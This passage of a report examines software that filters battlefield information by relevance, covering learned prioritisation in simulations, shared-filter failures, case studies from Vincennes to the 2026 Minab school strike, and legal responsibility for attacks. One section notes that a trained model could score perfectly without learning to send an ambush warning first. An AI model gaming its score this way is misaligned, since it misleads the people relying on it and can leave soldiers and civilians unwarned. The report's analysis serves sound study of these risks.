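The researchers then tried a method that set priorities just before sending. On the same 40-radio network, the penalty fell to about 2.7 times that of the fixed rules, and on a heavily congested 13-radio network it was 10% lower than that of the fixed rules. The new method also used a different learning algorithm, so timing may not explain the whole improvement. Still, it makes sense to set a priority no earlier than the decision to send.

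Uncrewed vehicles may be especially vulnerable to outdated context. *An Ontology-driven Dynamic Knowledge Base for Uninhabited Ground Vehicles* (Win, Walters and colleagues, 2026) says that they rely heavily on information people load before the mission, and proposes a store of mission information that is updated as the mission changes. Without a driver to hear over the radio that the plan has changed and ask for new reports, a vehicle needs software to recognise that its instructions are out of date.

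### Feedback only on what arrives

A filter that learns from users' ratings gets no ratings for the reports it withholds, so it can correct an overestimate of a report's usefulness but not an underestimate. Over time, it can become stricter without anyone intending it.

A filter that works as designed can mislead a force through bad luck alone. Suppose reports of digging beside a road are useful 30% of the time, and the filter permanently stops sending any kind of report that users rate as useful less than 20% of the time in its first ten deliveries. The digging reports are useful often enough to keep, but there is about a 15% chance that at most one of the first ten will be useful and the filter will drop them. With 20 such kinds of report, the filter would drop three on average. Its ratings might even improve afterwards, because users would receive fewer useless reports and would not know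 about the useful ones they had lost.

Craggs and colleagues had a related problem in training. On a congested network, many messages never leave the queue, so changing their priority has almost no visible effect and the software learns little from it. In a simulator, researchers can at least apply a penalty for each message that does not arrive, because the simulator has a complete record of where everyone is and what they should have received. Soldiers' devices have no such record, so Gopalan and colleagues treat the score as a tool for training a model before use and consider it unsuitable for setting priorities in the field.

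This solves one problem but creates another, because the model learns whatever values the experts put into the score. The penalties described above are the same for a late text message about an ambush as for one about a broken tent. A model could therefore achieve a perfect score without learning to send the ambush warning first.

Training in a simulator also allows harmless experiments. One model that Craggs and colleagues trained chose a priority at random 10% of the time. Doing the same in combat would mean deliberately delaying some urgent messages, which few commanders would accept.

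### Different pictures that look the same

On a voice network, everyone listening hears the same warning and knows that the others could hear it too. A filter that selects information separately for each unit removes this assurance. Suppose a patrol changes its route and passes close to a mortar target. The battalion staff see the change on their map and assume that the mortar crew can see it too. If the crew's filter has withheld the update, the staff may never call to warn them. The error is more dangerous because both the staff and the crew believe they are seeing the same information.

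Small gaps add up across a force. If five units each receive 90% of the important reports, and their misses are independent, only 59% of those reports reach all five. Although each unit's map is nearly complete, a staff officer who assumes that all five have a randomly chosen important report will be wrong about two times in five.

Differences in accuracy can mislead people too. In the SMARTNet experiment, the adaptive rules made one platoon's positions more reliable and another's less reliable during the same advance. A company commander would have seen ordinary symbols for both platoons, with nothing to show which positions were more reliable.

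A broken link can leave soldiers with a map that is only partly up to date. In *Robustness of Middleware Communication in Contested and Dynamic Environments*, Szabo, Craggs and colleagues (2022) disconnected a gateway halfway through simulated missions. In the larger network, this cut the gateway's 12 subordinate radios off from the rest of the force, but they could still exchange messages with one another. Soldiers in such a group would see their neighbours' symbols moving normally while everything beyond the group slowly went out of date. Unless the map shows each symbol's age, the moving symbols could make the whole display seem current.

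### The same gap everywhere

Giving every unit the same filter reduces some of these differences, but many units can then miss the same thing. Suppose each of three companies has a 5% chance of missing a certain warning. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it about once in 8,000 times. If they share a filter that scores the warning the same way for each company, all three will miss it once in 20 times. Real companies have different locations and missions, so the true figure would usually lie in between.

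A shared gap also weakens the usual way of checking a doubtful map, which is to ask a neighbouring unit. If both units' software has withheld reports of the same vehicle, the neighbour's map is empty too, and its answer that nothing is there will seem to confirm the first unit's map.

Designers can share one model across units so that it learns faster from everyone's experience. Szabo and colleagues ran 24 simulations at once with 13 radios in each, so every step gave the shared model 312 examples. They acknowledge that their approach assumes all units are identical and observe their surroundings in the same way, which fails when the network splits or an enemy interferes. The 2025 models still used one policy for the whole friendly team. Whether units share a model also matters for a real force because NGC2 has a common baseline, although a common data layer does not require every unit to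 use the same relevance model.

An enemy could also exploit a shared filter. Armies have long tried to look unimportant to the people watching them, and they could also try to make their activity look like something the software ignores. If every unit has the same filter, one successful deception could hide something from the whole force, whereas it might fail against some units if they had different filters or human observers.

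### Losing messages at random instead

Supporters of filtering can reply that a crowded network without a filter also loses messages, important and trivial alike. Suppose 200 of the 3,445 tracks in the earlier example were important and the network could carry only 997. Choosing those 997 at random would lose about 142 of the important tracks, compared with 12 for the hypothetical filter.

Balasoiu and colleagues' simulated battle supports part of this reply. Each side had a headquarters and six mobile units, but only the friendly side communicated. On the limited network, each unit could send one message every two time steps.

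| Friendly communication | Friendly losses | Enemy losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 58% |
| Limited, no priorities | 76% | 70% |
| Limited, enemy positions first | 61% | 54% |
| Limited, experts' adaptive rules | 77% | 70–72% |
| Unlimited | 45% | 85% |

A limited network without priorities was worse for the friendly side than no network at all. The paper does not establish why, but orders to converge on an enemy may have reached some units late, so the units arrived one at a time.

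The same results also weaken the case for expert-written filters, which did no better than having no priorities. The experts had put orders and news of destroyed units first, and moved status reports up during combat so that damaged units could retreat in time. Putting enemy positions first reduced friendly losses, but enemy losses fell by about as much, so it seems to have reduced the amount of fighting rather than made it more effective.

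Whether a filter helps also depends on how congested the network is. When Szabo and colleagues disconnected a gateway on a heavily congested network, their two learned methods had penalties 21% and 26% lower than those from sending messages in order of arrival. On uncongested networks, the learned methods did slightly worse. A filter that helps during jamming may therefore do harm if it keeps withholding messages after the jamming stops.

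Repetition overcomes random message loss. If a network loses 71% of messages at random and a vehicle reports its position ten times, there is a 97% chance that at least one report gets through. A filter, however, can withhold all ten if it scores the vehicle as irrelevant.

Overload is also easier to notice. At one exercise with 19,000 real and simulated elements, many command systems could not cope and staff went back to paper maps, according to *C2 Down Under*, a page from Systematic, which makes SitaWare. The staff knew they needed another source. An Australian colonel cited on the page blamed the problem mainly on incompatible systems and message formats.

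But a network without a filter rarely loses messages at random. Jamming and hills can cut off all the units in one valley, and a queue that sends the oldest message first delivers old news while fresh reports wait. In a second version of the simulated battle, with a stationary enemy, Balasoiu and colleagues scored the friendly side on the damage it inflicted minus the damage it suffered. The friendly side scored −6.8 with no messages, 0.8 when it sent the oldest first, 6.6 when it sent the newest first, and 15.3 with the best learned policy.

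Sending the newest message first achieved much of the possible gain without estimating relevance. It also needs no user ratings and no user context, which can go out of date. However, a burst of trivial new messages can delay an older warning until it is too late.

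## What part has missing or machine-selected information played in real incidents?

Investigations of wrongful attacks have often found that someone in the force, or one of its computers, already had the information that should have stopped the attack. In the five cases here, that information was on a ship's computer, with air controllers, in an analyst's chat message, on a list at headquarters, and in a software tool that nobody had connected to the official database. US forces carried out all five attacks, but the United States has published more of its investigations than most countries, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen elsewhere.

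### The airliner over the Persian Gulf

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system. Shortly before the ship fired, crew members reported an aircraft descending at 7,800 feet and about 450 knots, but Aegis recorded it climbing at about 12,000 feet and about 380 knots. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off, inside a commercial air corridor, while transmitting a civilian identification code.

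The correct altitude was therefore a few feet from the captain, Will Rogers, but he never saw it. The large screens in front of him showed the positions of aircraft but not their altitudes. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller displays, and an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers relied on what the crew said over their headsets, and he decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

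Fogarty traced the error to a brief military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off. After one crew member announced an F-14, another seems to have unconsciously distorted the readings to fit an attack. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if his only information had been the system's own data.

A later study at the Naval Postgraduate School offered a different explanation. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant US aircraft that happened to be descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read the US aircraft's correct altitude instead of the airliner's. If that happened, the software was partly at fault, because it reused a number that people were still saying aloud.

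The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced crews in the programme's tests also remembered climbing aircraft as descending and confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. The researchers built a prototype display, now historical, with an arrow beside each altitude to show whether it was rising or falling. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. The designers chose not to have the software filter the data, but it did line up the highest-priority tracks along the bottom of the screen.

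Eight expert teams each fought two simulated scenarios with an earlier version of the display and two without it. The teams asked fewer clarifying questions when they had the display, identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each part of the display contributed, so the arrow's effect is unknown. Taking more defensive actions is an improvement only when the contact is hostile.

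### Patriot's missile labels

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They killed the two crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Between the two losses, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar after its warning equipment indicated that a radar was targeting the aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

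Patriot's software labels each track by comparing its speed, height and path with criteria for different kinds of threat. The Tornado was descending towards the battery and met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the software labelled it as one. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria had been set to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and that narrower criteria based on what Iraq was known to have would have been less likely to fit a Tornado.

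Two other safeguards failed. The battery sent the aircraft a coded radio query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without alerting its crew. The battery also lacked the codes for another identification mode. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to its battalion headquarters, which had a wider view of the airspace. The battery's crew saw an object labelled as a missile heading towards them, received no friendly reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

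A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reached similar conclusions in 2005. It found that identification equipment had worked poorly, that systems did not share and match their tracks well enough, that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and that the Army had trained operators to trust software that was largely automatic.

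The task force also counted nine ballistic missile engagements and 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With so many more friendly aircraft than missiles, even an excellent classifier could be wrong in a large share of its missile labels. Suppose the software correctly labels all nine missiles and wrongly labels one sortie in 10,000 as a missile. It would produce about four false missile labels, so almost a third of its missile labels would be wrong, even though it classified 99.99% of the sorties correctly.

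*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a paper for the Army Research Laboratory, also attributes Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft to misclassified tracks. It argues that automation had changed the operators' job from controlling the system to supervising it, which can reduce their situational awareness and let their skills decay. At one level of the automation scale it reproduces, the computer gives an operator limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. An operator in that position needs a reason not to fire, which a label and a missing reply do not provide. The battery that shot down the Tornado had no data link that might have provided one. The Army's newer IBCS network is meant to reduce this isolation by combining tracks from many radars.

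Patriot's classifier selected what the crew had to think about by putting a conclusion on the screen, while the information that could have contradicted it was elsewhere. It was not a relevance filter, because it did not control which reports were sent to whom.

### From "child" to "adolescent"

In the Uruzgan strike, people filtered the information that reached the ground commander. Early on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team in Afghanistan was worried about three vehicles several kilometres away. A Predator drone followed them for more than three hours. Its crew in Nevada and analysts in Florida watched the same video, and the analysts sent the crew typed messages. The commander depended on what the crew passed on by radio. US helicopters then attacked the vehicles, which were carrying civilians. The Americans counted 15 or 16 men killed, while local elders counted 23 dead, including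 two small boys.

The analysts had reported at least one child. In their recorded conversation, the crew doubted this, partly because they did not think children would be out at that hour. They also complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than weapons. Over several messages, "children" became "adolescents", and the final update mentioned a single adolescent. Someone on the radio remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous, although nobody had established that the boy had one.

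Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the attack for the US command in Afghanistan, concluded that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyse their own evidence of this for the ground commander. For example, the vehicles were driving away from the US troops by the time of the attack.

The crew passed on a version of the report that was easier to reconcile with an attack they already expected, much as the Vincennes crew had done with an altitude. Bandwidth cannot explain this loss, since "child" takes no longer to send than "adolescent", and no one withheld the whole report. The ground commander had no way of knowing that the analysts' first description had been stronger.

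The case also illustrates a risk of software that learns from people. A relevance filter trained on this crew's reactions would have learned to give reports of children a low score.

### The hospital on the no-strike list

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The charity had given the US military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list, a database of places that forces must not attack.

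According to the US Central Command investigation, the crew had taken off in a hurry, without a normal briefing or the list, to help troops thought to be under fire. During the flight, voice radio still worked, but a communications failure stopped the aircraft from sending video or exchanging electronic messages, so headquarters could not send the list or see what the crew saw.

The crew meant to attack a building that the Taliban had captured from Afghanistan's intelligence service. They had the correct coordinates, but they had moved farther away after what they believed was a missile attack. The distance made the targeting system less accurate, and it pointed to an empty field. The crew then looked for the nearest large building that matched a spoken description and found the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew trusted the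 description instead.

The crew's headquarters at Bagram had one more chance to stop the attack. About a minute before firing, the crew radioed in the coordinates of the building they were about to hit, which were the hospital's. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack began at 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff reached a US officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20, but headquarters didn't realise what was happening until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

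A relevance filter could have helped here by checking the distance between two places, one of the simplest tests in DSPro. Software at Bagram could have compared the coordinates with every entry on the list in well under a second and shown the staff the hospital's entry. But the coordinates arrived by voice, so someone would still have had to type them in, and the staff would have had less than a minute to act. A copy of the list on the aircraft would have been safer because it would not have depended on a working link.

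### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base that US forces were attacking.

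The UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official inquiry to have published its findings so far. In September 2026 it found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that the school building was the intended point of impact, Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports. The mission blamed a failure to update the targeting intelligence and to check that the building was a military objective. It also said US forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*.

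The US government rejected the report. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of what is known about the US targeting system's inner workings comes from anonymous officials speaking to journalists. These officials describe a failure involving an old record of a building, which is different from a failure involving a new report of a commander, though both could have happened.

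The change on the ground was publicly visible. The school and the base shared a compound in 2013. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no connection to the official targeting database. The people who built the target list from that database therefore did not receive the analyst's note.

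Analysts might have corrected the official record before the war if they had reviewed it. They had thousands of targets to update in a hurry, and put moving targets and immediate threats to US forces first. Fixed sites had a lower priority, so the record for the base was more than ten years old when the war began, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets*, which summarises a CNN investigation. The New York Times (2026) adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy.

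People did this relevance ranking, and when time ran out, the items ranked last went unreviewed. The analysts reviewed moving targets first, which makes sense for checking locations, since a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within minutes. A building stays in place, but its use can change, and this order left outdated records of building use in the database.

Both the older database, from the 1980s, and its partly finished AI-backed replacement marked records that needed review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of these targets anyway, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". Central Command then produced coordinates from the outdated data, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. A July letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) refers to the school's inclusion on lists of "verified targets".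 If that was the label commanders saw, it would have hidden the record's age.

The warning may also have been too general. If, hypothetically, half of 2,000 targets had the same "needs review" mark, a commander would know the list was unreliable but not which entry concealed a school. The commander would have learned that from the analyst's note. There were also fewer staff who might have looked for such details, because Central Command had cut its ten-person team for preventing civilian harm to one, although Straight Arrow News says it later refilled some of the posts.

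How far AI was responsible for the deadly school strike in Iran is disputed. US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merged radar, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a common operational picture and proposed which unit should strike each target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. That same month, sources told Semafor that humans were at fault for the school strike (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*).

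Later reporting gave AI a larger role in the Iran school strike. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Outlook India, citing The Washington Post, reports that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to catch stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its flaws, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software.

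These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The software could have worked as Palantir intended while the staff relied on it for a check it did not perform. Automation bias would then have contributed to the attack without any malfunction, as it did in the experiments where people missed what an aid had not flagged. The public evidence does not establish that Maven ranked the school highly, or that it had the analyst's note and left it out.

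An officer from outside Central Command finished a first version of the Pentagon's report in April. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the military had still not ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. One official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review and needed more time because the failures went back years. In late November there was still no official explanation, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which cites The Atlantic.

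### Human and machine filtering in practice

No public official inquiry has yet blamed an automated relevance filter for a wrongful attack. The Patriot inquiries come closest, because they blame software that classified what people saw. The Pentagon's report on Minab could change this if it describes what Maven selected and left out.

The table gives a judgement on whether software that scored relevance correctly would have made a difference in each case.

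| Incident | What the decision-maker lacked | Main obstacle | Would correct relevance scoring have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | The airliner was climbing | Spoken reports and a display without altitude trends | Perhaps, by putting the trend on the captain's screen |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | The "missile" was a friendly aircraft | Broad criteria, failed identification and no data link | Not without a link |
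| Uruzgan, 2010 | Analysts had seen a child | A drone crew that doubted the report | Yes, if it sent the original message to the ground team |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The building was a hospital | A missing list, a failed link and an unnoticed match | Yes, at headquarters |
| Minab, 2026 | The building was a school | An unconnected tool, a low priority for review and overridden warnings | Only if someone had connected the tool |

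The lack of an inquiry that blames a filter is weak evidence that filters are safe. Few forces have used them in combat for long, and their failures would be hard to find. Fogarty could establish what the Vincennes crew had misread because Aegis had recorded it, and McHale had a transcript of the drone crew's conversation. An investigator examining a relevance filter would need a similar record of every report it withheld, the score it gave each one and the user context it held at the time. The early NGC2 prototype did not even log its users' actions.

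These cases also cannot show whether people or machines filter better. Inquiries examine disasters, and nobody counts the times a radio operator or a piece of software passed on the right warning. Comparing two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties with one disastrous drone relay would require knowing how many relays went well.

The cases do show that the two kinds of filter fail differently. The Uruzgan crew altered a report because of what they expected, and another crew with the same messages might have passed it on unchanged. At every battery with the same settings, Patriot's criteria would have labelled as a missile any aircraft with that speed and path. That makes a machine's error more widespread but easier to reproduce and correct. The Army could narrow the criteria for every battery at once, but it would have to train each drone crew to pass on reports they don't believe.

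The cases also don't support a simple rule about whether to trust the machine. The Patriot crew believed a wrong label. In three others, people set aside or failed to use correct information from a machine: Aegis had the right altitude, the gunship's targeting system eventually pointed to the right building, and the databases marked old records for review. A general instruction to be more sceptical of software might have saved the Tornado, and it might have saved the school if staff had checked the age of the records themselves instead of expecting Maven to do it. It would not have helped the airliner or the hospital.

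## Who answers for a decision made on machine-selected information?

When an attack kills civilians by mistake, courts and military investigators judge the people behind it largely on the information they had, or should have had, at the time. A relevance filter helps determine what that information was. An artillery officer whose filter withheld a report of civilians can truthfully say that the screen showed no sign of them. If courts and investigators always accepted this as a complete defence, a force could protect its officers from prosecution by filtering more strictly, but if they never accepted it, officers would have to answer for millions of reports that nobody could have read.

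States wrote most of the applicable law before relevance filters existed, and no court appears to have ruled on one. The answer has to come from older judgments and treaties, beginning with the case of a German general who devastated a Norwegian province.

### The general in Finnmark and the unread reports

In late 1944, Lothar Rendulic's army was retreating from Finland into northern Norway with Soviet troops in pursuit. Rendulic expected them to keep coming by land and sea, so his troops removed the people of Finnmark and destroyed the province's housing, ports, bridges and communications. The Soviet troops did not follow as far as he had feared. A US military tribunal in Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostages Case. In its February 1948 judgment, the tribunal accepted that, in retrospect, the destruction might have been unnecessary. It convicted Rendulic of other crimes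 but acquitted him on the charge over the destruction, because it was "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He had little information about Soviet intentions, and extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

This reasoning protects people who make honest mistakes with poor information, and would protect many users of a filter. But the enemy and the weather limited what Rendulic knew, whereas a force chooses its own filter settings.

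The tribunal was much stricter about information that a headquarters already had. Several of the generals claimed that reports had never come to their attention. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records the tribunal's answer that army commanders cannot ordinarily deny knowing about reports their headquarters received, because subordinates sent the reports for the commanders' benefit. The generals had telephones, radio, telegraph and couriers, and heard from their units every day. The tribunal added that a general governing occupied territory must ask for more when reports are incomplete, and that failing to ask is itself a breach of duty. This reasoning helped convict Wilhelm List, whose headquarters had received reports of thousands of unlawful reprisal killings.

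Taken literally, the rule would mean that a division commander knows everything in the division's shared data layer. That could be millions of reports an hour by the 2010 estimate of military reporting, so a court would probably look for a way to narrow the rule. The 1948 judgment provides two. First, it concerned reports that people had sent to a particular headquarters, whereas nobody addresses the reports in a shared data layer to the commander. Second, the judges blamed generals for not asking for more information when a report was inadequate "on its face", but a map looks complete even after a filter has removed something from it.

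The killings List ignored also went on for months, so the judgment is a better guide to how a commander should manage a flow of information over a long campaign than to how an officer should treat one missing report in the minutes before firing.

### What an attacker has to find out

The main modern duty comes from *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The article opens with a broader duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

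Several states have declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander under fire may therefore do less checking than one with more time. States have also declared what information they will judge commanders on, and differences in their wording could matter for filtered reports. The entry *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists most of these declarations. The British one appears in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The last column below is an interpretation that a court might not share.

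| State | Information that counts | Does it include a report in the shared store that the filter withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time | Probably not |
| Germany | All information available to the person responsible, without hindsight | Unclear |
| Australia, Italy | Information from all sources that is available to them | Unclear |
| Canada, Ireland, United Kingdom | Information "reasonably available" | Yes, if the officer had the time and means to search |
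| Belgium | Relevant information that is available and that was feasible to obtain | Yes, if a search was feasible |

Canada adds that nobody can judge a decision using information that "has subsequently come to light". A withheld report fits that description for the officer, but not for the force, which had it all along. These differences could also divide allies, since an Austrian and a Belgian officer might use the same data layer and miss the same report, but have different legal defences.

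### The reasonably well-informed person

Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years of the siege. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set out a test for whether an attack was disproportionate. A court should ask whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available to them, could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians.

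Under this test, the defence in a filtering case would point out that the perpetrator's circumstances included the filter. The prosecution would reply that a reasonably well-informed officer knows that filters leave things out, and that reasonable use of a searchable store includes searching it. The prosecution's argument should become stronger as armies train more people on these systems.

Under the Galić judgment, an attacker who fails the test is a criminal only if they acted wilfully, which includes accepting the possibility of killing civilians (recklessness) but not merely failing to think about it (negligence). The judgment also requires proof that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the people under attack were civilians. The ICTY's own summary of the test omits "should have been aware", and the liability of an officer with a filtered screen could depend on those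 words.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a higher standard for conviction. To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm. An officer who never received the report would usually have a good defence there.

Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop their subordinates' crimes. Article 86 of the protocol applies if they knew about a breach or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that one was happening or about to happen. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who knew or "should have known". The Rome Statute's wording can cover a commander who had no information because they never arranged to get any. Case Matrix Network, which helps lawyers organise evidence in war crimes cases, lists, as one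 kind of evidence, proof that a commander had the means to obtain information about crimes and failed to do so.

A filter could keep commanders from seeing reports that they have a legal duty to act on. Suppose a brigade commander is preparing to cross a river when a medic reports that soldiers are beating prisoners. A filter based on the current mission could give the report a very low score because it has nothing to do with the crossing. A force could avoid this problem with a simple rule that reports of possible crimes always go to the commander and a legal adviser, whatever their score.

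### A hypothetical case: the pump house

At 13:20, a team that works with local civilians reports that about 40 people are sheltering in a pump house. The report enters the division's shared data layer. At 14:05, a drone finds an enemy mortar firing 30 metres from the pump house. An artillery battery 15 kilometres away gets the mortar's position. The officer in charge has a map that shows the mortar but no civilians, and at 14:12 orders the battery to fire. The shells kill 20 civilians.

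The filter had scored the report for the battery using the same four criteria and weights as in the earlier example of the convoy and the mortar crew.

| Criterion | Weight | Distance measured from the guns | Distance measured from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Time until it matters | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Mission and role | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Affiliation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **2.9** | **5.6** |

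The threshold was 5, and the filter withheld the report because it measured distance from the guns. Measuring from the recipient makes sense for a convoy, which is in danger from things near it. But artillery does its damage where the shells land. If the filter had rescored the report using the distance from the target, the officer would have received it.

The mortar was a lawful target. The legal issues are whether anyone should have done more to find out about the civilians, and whether the deaths they should have expected were excessive compared with the advantage of destroying one mortar.

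**The firing officer** had seven minutes. If the link was working and a search for reports near the target took ten seconds, it is hard to argue that searching was infeasible. If jamming had cut the link at 14:00, the officer would be in much the same position as Rendulic. The answer could also change if the mortar was killing friendly troops and every second mattered, though someone else at the battery might still have had time to search.

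Failing to search could breach Article 57 without being a war crime. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would need evidence that the officer accepted the risk of killing civilians. Such evidence might show that the officer knew the filter had hidden reports of civilians the previous week and fired without checking. Without it, the case would most likely end as the Kunduz hospital case did. US Central Command concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties, and none faced criminal charges.

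**The commander who approved the settings** would be hard to prosecute for a subordinate's crime if the firing officer did not commit one, so the officer's honest mistake would protect the commander too. Approving a threshold months before the attack probably does not count as "planning or deciding upon" it, though it could breach the wider duty of constant care.

The commander's responsibility depends largely on what they knew about the filter. If nobody had tested it with reports of civilians, the commander was arguably negligent. If an exercise had shown that it withheld one in five reports of civilians near targets, and the commander kept the settings to save bandwidth, then the commander accepted the possibility of civilian deaths. That resembles recklessness as the Galić judgment defines it. A prosecution at the ICC would be less likely to succeed, because the commander did not know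 about this attack in advance.

**The data staff** who entered the distance rule did not choose the target or decide to fire. If they skipped a required test, their army could discipline them. They would realistically face criminal liability only if they knew they were helping someone commit a crime, for example by hiding reports of civilians so that attacks would continue.

**The vendor** may have supplied the distance rule as a default, but the ICC can try only people, and the company's engineers would not have known about the attack. Civil courts may not help the victims either. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the dead sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both, relying on the combat exception in the law that lets people sue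 the government. The army could still use its contract to demand a correction or a refund.

Vendors have another reason for caution because, according to ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a technology company's facilities can become lawful targets if they contribute effectively to an enemy's military action. The document advises companies to consider how armies might use their products and to take steps to avoid contributing to violations.

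**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible, at least in theory. Article 91 of the protocol makes it responsible for everything done by members of its armed forces, so nobody has to find one person who knew enough to be guilty. Its own team wrote the report, and its filter kept the report from its battery. The state could still argue that it had taken every feasible precaution, but it would have to defend the whole system, not just the seven minutes.

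Enforcing that responsibility is difficult because international courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on whether the ship's crew or its equipment had met the legal standard. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

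### Is the existing law enough?

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in a 2013 article on autonomous weapons that someone can be responsible for an attack even if no person controlled it directly, because a person decided to use the weapon. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that how certain attackers must be before they act depends on the situation. An officer about to shell a village should check more carefully than one about to shell an empty ridge, particularly if the attack can wait.

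This approach works well for the search in the pump house case. It also exposes a weakness of using one relevance threshold for everything, since a report that might stop an attack on a village should not need as high a score as a routine update. But people can adjust how carefully they check only if they know how uncertain they are, and the filter removed the report that would have given the officer a reason to be uncertain.

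Others believe that software creates a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, whose makers and users may be unable to predict what they will do. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that it could be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) raises a related worry about software that supports human decisions. It warns that automation bias and opaque systems can weaken the judgement that legal compliance depends on, gradually reducing protection for civilians.

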